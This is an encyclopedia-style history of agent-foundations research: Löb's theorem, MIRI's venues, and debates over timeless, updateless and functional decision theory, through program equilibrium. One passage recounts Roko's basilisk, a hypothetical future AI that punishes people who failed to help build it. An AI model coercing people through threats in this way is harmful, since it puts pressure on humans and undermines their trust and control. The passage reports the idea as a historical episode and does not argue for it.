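# Public exchange in the history of agent-foundations theory

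## What agent foundations is and how its results circulated

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how an idealised agent should reason about logic, itself and the successors it might build, and how it should make decisions. A few dozen people have done most of this research, many of them at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was founded in 2000 and turned from public outreach to technical research in early 2013. MIRI gathered its open problems into a single agenda with six supporting papers, which it announced in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), and added "Agent Foundations" to the agenda's title in 2016.

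Most agent-foundations theory reached readers through blog posts, forum comments, workshops and mailing lists, and only sometimes through journals. In 2018, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in a strategy update that the institute would keep most new results internal by default. The field has therefore tried both open and closed circulation, and its record bears on whether a few dozen theorists can make progress when hardly anyone else can read their work.

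### A program that might rewrite itself

*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015), a set of lecture notes for newcomers by the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, opens with a toy problem. Deep Thought 1.0 is a program that acts only when it can show that an action has good consequences on balance. It must decide whether to build Deep Thought 2.0, a version of itself with stronger powers of deduction.

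The consequences of building version 2.0 include everything it will do, and version 1.0 cannot work all of that out beforehand. If it could, version 2.0 would be no smarter than version 1.0. So version 1.0 needs a general argument that version 2.0's actions will be good. The argument is that version 2.0 has the same goals, makes reliable deductions, and acts only on what it deduces. The problem is the claim that its deductions are reliable, and explaining why requires some logic.

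People who worried about advanced AI cared about this puzzle because they expected a machine to become smarter than humans partly by improving itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that the outcome would then depend on how well the first version reasons about its own modifications. They did not think testing would be enough. Their example is an evolutionary search program meant to design an oscillator. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the circuit would never have revealed this solution.

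Soares and Fallenstein used computer chess as their model for what theory could contribute. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea explains what practical chess programs are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of account for general intelligence before anyone built a generally intelligent system. They conceded that in many fields the application has come before the theory.

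On LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning, readers challenged LaVictoire's notes. One asked why people shouldn't leave the problem to a strong AI, which would solve it better than they could. The reply was that an AI of roughly human ability might find a sloppy solution that changes its successor's values, and the successor might then be clever enough to preserve the wrong values for good. Another reader doubted the set-up, saying that nothing in the AI literature suggests that agents work by deduction. Answering a similar question, LaVictoire admitted that he was starting where progress was easiest. People can prove theorems about deterministic objects inside formal systems, and he expected many of the phenomena to survive the addition of randomness and limited computing power. That is a reasonable way to start, but it leaves a large gap between the theorems and any actual machine, and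 much of the later disagreement about the field's value is about how large that gap is.

### Proof, soundness and Löb's theorem

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference, stated exactly enough that a machine can check every step. A proof is a finite chain of such steps ending in the sentence to be proved. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the whole numbers.

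A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a system that is still consistent but proves a falsehood.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to give every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. PA can therefore express facts about its own proofs. Write □P for the arithmetical sentence "PA proves P", and PA ⊢ P for the fact that PA does prove P. Löb's theorem is then:

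**If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.**

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it already proves P. PA also proves this theorem about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that everything PA proves is true of the whole numbers. Every sentence of the form □P → P is therefore true, so it is odd that PA can prove hardly any of the interesting ones.

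The proof resembles an old trick in ordinary language, which Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, spelled out. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose it is true; then A follows. But that is exactly the conditional the sentence expresses, so the sentence is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A was. Replace "true" with "provable" and the paradox becomes a theorem:

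1. Suppose PA ⊢ □P → P. Gödel's method yields a sentence L with PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P).
2. PA can reason about the consequences of a proof of L, so PA ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P).
3. PA can also verify that a given proof is a proof, so PA ⊢ □L → □□L. Together with step 2 this gives PA ⊢ □L → □P.
4. The supposition in step 1 turns this into PA ⊢ □L → P. That conditional is equivalent to L, so PA ⊢ L.
5. Since PA proves L, it proves □L, and by step 4 it proves P.

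Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, follows from Löb's theorem when P is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it also proved 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

Löb's theorem implies that a system such as Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove that everything it proves is true. For a particular sentence S, PA cannot even prove "if PA proves S, then S is true" unless it also proves S. This does not cast doubt on PA, and a stronger system, such as standard set theory, can prove that PA is sound.

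### Uncertainty about logic, and Newcomb's problem

Deep Thought 1.0 also has the more ordinary difficulty that it may know every line of version 2.0's code and still not know what the code will do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a box containing an elaborate machine that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is inside has a familiar kind of uncertainty, which probability theory handles well. Someone else may have the full blueprint, which determines where the ball will come out, and still be unable to predict the chute because the machine is too complicated to trace.

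Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty, because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of every hypothesis. A perfectly coherent assignment of probabilities to mathematical sentences would have to respect all implications between them, including those that would take a billion years to find. Soares and Fallenstein trace attempts to assign such probabilities back to work by Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. In 2014 they thought none of the existing proposals was satisfactory for a reasoner with limited time.

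Decision theory, the last piece of background, is the study of what makes a choice rational. Philosophers usually introduce its main dispute with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

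Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so you take one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you count only what the act causes, and your choice can't change what is already in the boxes. If the chance that the opaque box is full is q, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so you take both whatever q is.

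Few humans can predict others that well, but a program can be copied, and other programs can read its code. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The two copies must act alike, but CDT doesn't account for this because neither copy's act causes the other's, so it recommends betrayal.

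### Where the work appeared

LessWrong, which opened in 2009, was the field's first public venue. Anyone could register, post and comment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, developed his own decision theory around 2005 but, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, wrote up little of it until 2009 and 2010.

Even then, results circulated only partly in the open. A decision theory workshop in March 2010 led to a private mailing list, and MIRI's review credits that list with much of the progress of the next few years, mostly by people who did not work there, such as Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev. Because the list was closed but included outsiders, its research is hard to classify as either public or secret.

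Research workshops followed. The first, in November 2012, brought together four people for a week, two of them from Google and one a student at Berkeley; MIRI (2013) announced its results the following March. The institute then held five in 2013:

| Workshop | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|
| April | 12 (5 stayed throughout) | 3 weeks |
| July | 8 | 1 week |
| September | 11 | 1 week |
| November (Oxford) | 11 | 1 week |
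| December | 13 | 1 week |

In all, 35 researchers attended that year. Fifteen had doctorates and three held faculty posts, so most were students and independent researchers. The meetings were closed to the public, but their results were usually released. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) released the December work, and the mathematician John Baez, who had taken part, wrote two public posts about it. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists six introductory workshops in the summer of 2015, with nine to eleven people at each, and for most of them it links to posts in which participants developed the projects further.

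By then those posts had a specialised venue, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. MIRI ran it privately for several months before opening it to the public on 18 March with *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). LaVictoire wrote in *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) that many early users came from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory. Moderators treated general philosophy of mind, futurism and even general mathematical logic as off-topic unless someone applied them to the forum's own problems.

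The AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018, with a test version in July and a full launch on 29 October. It covered all technical work on making AI safe. Only members could post there, and it began with 50 to 100 of them. Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, wrote that researchers had some needs "best met with a semi-private forum". Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, described a compromise in which every post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and members could promote good outside comments to the Alignment Forum. One LessWrong user complained under Arnold's post that the arrangement emphasized the lower standing of everyone without an invitation.

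Some results also appeared on arXiv, a preprint server where mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before or instead of formal review. A smaller number appeared in journals, conferences and edited books. These channels reach academics who don't read forums, but they are slower. MIRI released its agenda in December 2014 and expected the book version in 2017. The field had no review venue of its own until 2024.

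### What outside readers can supply

Readers outside the inner circle can find errors in a theory, add ideas to it, join the work, connect it with existing literature, and judge whether it has any value. A channel may be good for some of these and poor for others, so it makes sense to consider each separately for any given result.

Löb's theorem came out of this kind of exchange. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked in the problem section of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability, and he gave one example that was provable and another that was refutable. *The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) recounts what followed. In a review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin pointed out that one of the formulas really expressed "a is provable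 or is equal to q", which is a different proposition even if it holds of the same numbers. The question was still open for the standard formula, and Löb proved that the sentence is provable in that case. His first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence. A footnote in the published paper credits the journal's referee with the more general formulation that is now usually cited.

Recruitment matters more in a field of a few dozen people than in a large one. Soares is the clearest example. He used MIRI's public list of recommended courses to learn enough mathematics to attend a workshop in 2013, while he worked at Google, and a year later he co-authored the research agenda. In the second half of 2013, MIRI received 227 serious workshop applications and considered 60 of them promising. Twenty-three of those applicants came that year, about half of them near strangers to MIRI. The review still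 judged that disappointingly little independent work had resulted, and that the people who contributed most had approached the problems with AI safety in mind. If so, strangers who are interested only in the mathematics contribute less to the field than a count of readers would suggest.

For every open problem Yudkowsky had described, the same review found earlier related work, in game theory, social choice theory, philosophy and computer science. Forum readers also made connections to earlier work. One asked LaVictoire about Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, programs that rewrite their own code once they find a proof that the change is useful. Someone who knew of a MIRI paper on that point answered months later.

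Of the five, a judgment of whether the work is worthwhile is the hardest to get from inside the institute. Academics whom MIRI hoped to recruit complained most often that its work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of reading. Soares guessed in 2018 that most people outside the institute would still consider its research to be only of academic interest, and he explained at length why his colleagues disagreed. MIRI stated in its 2013 review that, counting his unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012 than the institute and its workshops made in 2013, a claim that outsiders had no way to check.

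## Functional decision theory: from forum posts to philosophy journals

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the best-known decision theory to come out of agent foundations, and academic decision theorists have mostly rejected it. It grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which appeared on LessWrong within a week of each other in August 2009.

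### What Yudkowsky had kept back

By the summer of 2009 Yudkowsky was telling LessWrong readers that he considered Newcomb's problem solved, apart from a few leftovers, but he had not told them the solution. He was willing to share it, but wrote that doing so would take a long series of posts and was not his highest priority. He had also offered to write it up as a doctoral thesis for any university that would let him skip the classes. Then he posted several decision problems that his theory could not handle and asked for help. One reader compared this to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity.

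In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) wrote that there was little hope of seeing Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) any time soon, so he had put together an alternative from ideas on the forum and a few of his own. A reader complained in the comments that people kept mentioning TDT "as though it refers to something real". Dai also asked Yudkowsky why he had never mentioned that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, which would have saved people a lot of guessing. Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky (2009) gave in, writing "All right, fine" at the start of his answer, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

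The idea Yudkowsky had kept back starts from two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. If you know the exact physical state of each and then learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will conclude that the Venus calculator shows it too. A standard causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, does not account for this inference, because nothing in it links the two displays once their physical states are known. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays.

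An agent's decision process is also a computation, so its result gets a node too. Under CDT, you set the node for your physical act to each possible value and work out what follows. Under TDT, you instead set the node for the result of your computation. Anything else that runs or simulates the same computation then changes along with your act, including the predictor's model of you in Newcomb's problem, so you take one box.

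Yudkowsky left out most of the supporting argument, and he admitted that he could not yet say how to draw the graph when one computation is only loosely correlated with another, or reasons about it without simulating it. One commenter challenged even this short version by imagining a prisoner's dilemma in which you enter a program against a pool of TDT agents, each of which has an even chance of facing your program or another TDT agent. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each and mutual betrayal 1 each, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the other with 0. If you enter a CDT program, each TDT agent values cooperation at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 and betrayal at 1, so it cooperates. Your program betrays it and gets 6, whereas a TDT program would have got 5. Even a TDT agent would therefore enter a CDT program, although TDT is supposed to endorse its own use.

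Yudkowsky replied that the case was an interesting dilemma but probably fell outside the class of problems he had claimed to solve. His answer to another commenter, Gary Drescher, got so long that he turned it into a post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). After years of saying little, he had published the core of the theory and begun defending it within days, because someone else had published first.

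### Choosing before you see anything

Dai's theory resembles TDT, but it also handles counterfactual mugging, one of the problems Yudkowsky had been unable to solve. *Timeline of decision theory* credits the problem to Vladimir Nesov, who introduced it in March 2009. In Dai's version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $100. On tails it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and you must decide whether to pay.

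After the coin toss, paying gains you nothing. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both CDT and EDT tell you to refuse, though you would have wanted to agree to pay if asked before the toss. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. TDT does not help, because a TDT agent takes account of the coin's result before deciding.

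Dai's agent never discards the tails branch. It has a list of programs that might describe its world. When it receives an input, it looks for every place where one of those programs calls the agent's decision algorithm with that input, and it picks the output with the best expected result across all of them. It therefore pays the $100. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that could estimate the consequences of each output and listed logical uncertainty as an open problem.

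In February 2010 Dai repaired a flaw in his own theory. The first version chose the best output for one input at a time. That can go wrong when two copies of an agent receive different inputs and need to give different answers, since neither copy's choice settles what the other should do. The repaired version chooses a whole policy, a mapping from every possible input to an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this as a formula. For each policy f, the agent computes

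EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives that history if it follows f. It finds the best policy once and afterwards only has to look up its answers.

Yudkowsky acknowledged at once that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems. The idea lasted, and by 2017 he and Nate Soares preferred a version of FDT in which agents choose policies. This is the clearest improvement that open circulation brought to the theory, and it came from people who did not work at MIRI.

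### A deleted post, and a search for a philosopher

The next year, Yudkowsky (2010) gave a longer account of TDT in *Timeless Decision Theory*, presenting it as an extension of causal graphs under which agents take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. One LessWrong reader looked for the promised formal presentation of the algorithm but found only an example and a note saying that the manuscript broke off there.

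That July a LessWrong user called Roko applied these ideas to blackmail. He argued that a future AI might have reason to punish people who had foreseen it but not helped to build it, because the prospect of punishment could have motivated them beforehand. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years. He wanted to keep the argument from spreading, but the ban made it famous as "Roko's basilisk".

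The deletion does not seem to have stopped work on decision theory in general. In August and September 2010, LessWrong users published new posts on how a program can reason about its own possible choices. But a central question for TDT and UDT is whether a rational agent gives in to threats from someone who can predict it, and for years readers could not discuss the best-known example on the site where most of the experts were. It is hard to say how much this held back the theory.

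After a decision theory workshop in September 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, commented on LessWrong that the hard part was writing up the results in a way that appeals to philosophers. MIRI had tried to pay the philosopher R. A. Briggs $20,000 to do it. Briggs had two decision theory papers in the *Philosopher's Annual*, a yearly selection of the best articles in philosophy, but according to Muehlhauser the job was too much work even for Briggs. He thought writing in the required style would drive Yudkowsky mad.

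### Functional decision theory

In the end Yudkowsky wrote the paper with Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, present EDT, CDT and FDT as three ways of doing one calculation. In each, you imagine taking each available act, estimate how good the result would be, and choose the best. The theories differ only in what you change when you imagine an act:

- Under EDT, you suppose you have learned that you will do it, and update all your beliefs accordingly.
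- Under CDT, you change the physical act and whatever it causes, and hold everything else fixed.
- Under FDT, you change the output of your decision function and whatever depends on that output, and hold everything else fixed.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the dependence in the last case subjunctive. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both answer 7336 to 6288 + 1048, whether or not they share any history. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the Paris one were green. Causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a clerk who writes down what the Paris calculator shows would have written a different number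 if the calculator had shown one.

Newcomb's problem, again with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, shows how FDT compares with the other two theories. As before, q is the chance that the opaque box is full.

| Theory | Chance it is full if you take one box | Chance it is full if you take both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
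| CDT | q | q | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The $999,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares print for one-boxing under EDT is a slip; their figure for FDT is correct. CDT agents take both boxes and usually get $1,000, because the predictor can foresee their choice.

EDT and FDT give the same answer here, but they differ on the smoking lesion problem. It is set in an imaginary world where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. Under EDT you don't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. Under CDT and FDT you smoke, since the lesion does not depend on your decision in either sense. FDT relies on the fact that a predictor, unlike a lesion, contains a model of your reasoning.

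In Parfit's hitchhiker, FDT recommends a different action from CDT and EDT. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to town only if she believes you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, and being left behind costs you the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once you are in town, paying brings you nothing, so under CDT and EDT you won't pay. Someone who won't pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while someone who will pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Under FDT you pay, because the driver's judgment depends on the same decision function that you use in town to decide whether to pay.

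If your decision function returns "one box" for a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Asking what would happen if it returned "both boxes" is asking about something impossible, which philosophers call a counterpossible, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, and their formula works only if someone supplies a graph of all the relevant dependencies. They consider the difficulty technical, because mathematicians reason about conjectures that may be false, but their critics thought it was much more fundamental.

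### The referee explains himself

Referees' reports are normally confidential, but Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, published most of his on his blog. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) wrote that he had recommended allowing resubmission after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. He noted that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 per cent of submissions. He did not think the paper was rejected because its authors were outsiders, and he thought a few more rounds of revision could probably have made it publishable.

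Schwarz separated his assessment of the paper from the question of whether FDT is right, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals. He thought a paper should make a significant point, explain it clearly, relate it correctly to the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments, and that this one did only the first.

His most useful complaint was that the paper kept switching between two questions: what would happen if you took one box, and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Suppose the boxes are transparent and you can see that the big one is empty. If you took only that box, you would get an empty box, and that English sentence means the same thing however rich FDT agents tend to be. He advised dropping every claim about the first question and defining the theory by the second.

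He also pressed the point about impossible suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If FDT works like that, then supposing that it recommends two boxes implies that the opaque box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars, and also a round square. An agent who makes such suppositions while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. That undermines the paper's claim that a well-known theorem about CDT, by the philosopher James Joyce, carries over to FDT. He found the literature thin as well: the paper ignored similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. (The public version does list a work by Gauthier among its forerunners.)

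Schwarz also rejects FDT because he finds its advice "insane". Suppose someone threatens to ruin you by revealing a secret, and you can stop them for good by paying $1. Under FDT you refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. In another of his cases, you know that having children will make you miserable, and you believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, you would probably not exist, so under FDT you have them and are miserable. He suggests that an agent could instead be built to resist blackmail by keeping CDT and giving the agent enough pride to prefer ruin to submission.

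Defenders of FDT answered on Schwarz's blog and on LessWrong. One argued that an FDT agent can never receive the threat if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, and seldom receives it if the blackmailer is only reliable. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thought a better test was how well a theory does across many decision problems, however they arise. He admitted that he could not prove this. In January 2019, the LessWrong user dxu suggested that the person receiving the threat might be only a hypothetical version of you, whose reaction determines whether the real you is ever threatened. A visitor copied parts of that comment to Schwarz's blog in May 2020. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and saw no argument that past circumstances should matter to a present choice.

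### Cheating Death in Damascus

A different paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by the philosopher Ben Levinstein and Soares, appeared in 2020 in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's most selective journals. MIRI had posted a draft in 2017, so the two papers circulated at the same time.

The title refers to an old puzzle for CDT. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." Death goes wherever he has predicted the man will be, and his predictions are very reliable. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Under CDT, if he is inclined to stay, he should expect Death in Damascus and flee. Once he is inclined to flee, he should expect Death in Aleppo and stay. Under FDT, he recognises that Death will be waiting wherever his decision process sends him, so he stays and at least saves the cost of the journey.

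Levinstein and Soares started from counterexamples to CDT and EDT, some already familiar to philosophers, and introduced FDT as a theory that handles both sets. They acknowledged in the abstract that a full version would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar. The longer paper had made much the same admission, but it also tried to diagnose everything wrong with both rival theories and establish FDT as their replacement, which gave a referee many more claims to dispute. FDT could therefore get into a leading journal without solving the problem of counterpossibles. Publication did not win many converts, though, and in 2026 a critic who had counted Levinstein as the one academic decision theorist to accept FDT issued a correction saying that Levinstein does not accept it.

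### The Bomb

In 2019 William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, took the dispute to LessWrong itself. He knew of only one earlier public discussion of FDT by an academic decision theorist, which was Schwarz's. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, built his main objection on this case:

You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

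Under CDT and EDT you pay the $100, while under FDT you take Left and burn, because if your decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thought taking Left violated a basic requirement he called Guaranteed Payoffs, that when you know for certain what each option will bring you, you should choose the best one.

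Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI who had commented on a draft, defended the recommendation. Someone disposed to take Right always pays $100. Someone disposed to take Left pays nothing, except in one case out of 10²⁴, when they die. Left is the better policy unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. To Demski, objecting that the bomb is in front of you now is like calling a good bet foolish because it lost. Another MIRI employee compared it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. He also pointed out that an agent who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs can't be trusted to pay a lost bet. But he admitted that he would like a better justification than FDT's defenders had yet given for considering everything that depends on a decision instead of only what it causes.

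Another commenter pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, it was right to take Left, and a real person who does see a bomb must be in the rare case of an error and should take Right, even under UDT. If the simulation also saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation, and the right choice depends on what you care about. Someone who cares only about themselves should take Right, because neither choice harms a simulation, but Left could kill a real person. UDT can't represent that kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thought this was a problem for applying UDT to humans, but less of one for AI systems, which need not be selfish in this way.

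Demski clarified that when FDT's defenders say it gets the most utility, they mean that it does best as judged by the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. MacAskill was struck that the 2017 paper never mentioned this criterion, and Demski agreed that the paper should have set out a simple case in which the criterion was precise. But the two still disagreed, because MacAskill saw no reason to judge an act by probabilities that you know are out of date.

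### What counts as the same algorithm?

MacAskill's other major objection concerns the definition of subjunctive dependence. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" there too, but the same algorithm in a different notation if it means "positive" there. He argued that no deeper fact settles which is true, because there are only two physical processes and our interpretations of them. On this view, whether the predictor ran your algorithm is equally arbitrary, and so is FDT's advice. Under a loose enough definition, some part of the US economy might also run your algorithm, and you would have to consider how your choice affects it.

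Many predictors don't run anything like your algorithm. Suppose one relies only on knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT then seems to treat the prediction as a mere correlation and recommend both boxes, although the appeal of taking one box in Newcomb's problem was supposed to motivate the theory. Several defenders accepted this, saying that you should take both because your choice won't change your nationality.

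The replies about the calculators were weaker. One commenter agreed that FDT is indeterminate but thought the calculators were a poor example, since they differ only by a translation, which can't matter to a predictor interested only in your choice. Demski accepted that a satisfactory theory must not connect your decisions to the US economy, and that nobody had such a theory. He argued that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computation a brain performs also needs a way to tell which computation that is. He had also argued that CDT faces its own version of the problem, since physics is mathematics, but he withdrew this argument after a reader replied that physical systems have well-defined causal counterfactuals.

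### The dispute in 2026

LessWrong users debated the arguments again in 2021, 2022 and 2025. In June 2026 a philosophy blogger posted a long attack arguing that FDT has almost no content, because every recommendation depends on what would follow if a mathematical function had returned something else. He considered an obvious repair, which is to ask what you would expect if you learned that your function returns a certain answer. But that turns FDT into a kind of EDT and brings back EDT's mistake in the smoking lesion problem. If a gene makes people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at the gene, then learning that you take one box is good news about your genes, even though your choice can't affect them.

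LessWrong's readers voted the post down to −13 points, but some of the comments were serious attempts to answer it. One commenter proposed that two processes are linked if the agent can prove what the other process will do from the assumption that its own function gives a certain answer. His example was twins playing a prisoner's dilemma in a red room and a blue room, written in two programming languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. The agent can show that neither the colour nor the language affects the answer, and so prove that the twins will act alike. This test gives a definite answer about the calculators without settling what an algorithm is. It belongs with a line of work on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, and it is little help with a human twin who is only similar.

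An essay posted to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026 tried to settle the argument by proposing that LessWrong's theorists had been doing "commitment theory" rather than decision theory. Everyone agrees, it argued, that binding yourself in advance to refuse blackmail is worth doing if you can. You could therefore make one general commitment now, to act from here on as you would have wanted to bind yourself to act. You would then behave as FDT recommends, and could say that it was worth becoming someone who would burn to death without claiming that burning to death is rational. MacAskill had come close to this in 2019, when he wrote that FDT was not playing the same game as CDT and EDT and that a causal decision theorist could ask separately what sort of person to be.

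The essay also repaired the Bomb case by specifying that the predictor foresaw what you would do on seeing a bomb, closing the gap the commenter had found seven years earlier. Its author still has the agent take Left and die, and doubts that the new framing can avoid metaphysics for good. The essay also leaves the problem of counterpossibles unsolved. When you face someone similar but not identical to you, you can't know what you should have committed to without knowing how their choice depends on yours. Yudkowsky had already included this problem in the list of gaps he published in August 2009.

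## Programs that cooperate by proof: from a forum puzzle to a logic journal

Nobody can yet say in general how one agent's choice depends on another's, but logic gives an exact answer in the following case. Two people each write a program to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, described a simple version to Filan (2026) in *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each player either takes $1 (defects) or gives the other player $3 (cooperates). Each ends up with $3 if both give and $1 if both take. But whatever the other player does, you are $1 better off if you take.

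### Cooperating only with copies

The oldest solution is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They trace it to R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s and say that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz reinvented it in 2004. Tennenholtz also introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs from which neither author can gain by switching. Two CliqueBots are one example, because if you submit anything else against a CliqueBot, it defects and you get at most $1 instead of $3.

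This kind of cooperation is fragile. Oesterheld pointed out that it fails if one program contains an extra space, or if one is written as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other as "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Two people who have not agreed on the exact text beforehand will almost certainly write programs that defect against each other.

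Your program could instead run the opponent's code and copy whatever it does. That works against many opponents, but when two such programs play each other, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes.

### A puzzle on LessWrong

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, set readers two puzzles. In the first, a program checks every possible proof up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 otherwise. What does it return?

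The program returns 1, though several readers thought it would return 0 and one argued that it would get stuck in an endless regress. By its code, a proof of "this program returns 1" would make it return 1. If the length limit is ignored, Peano arithmetic (PA) can verify this, and by Löb's theorem PA then proves that the program returns 1, so the program finds a proof.

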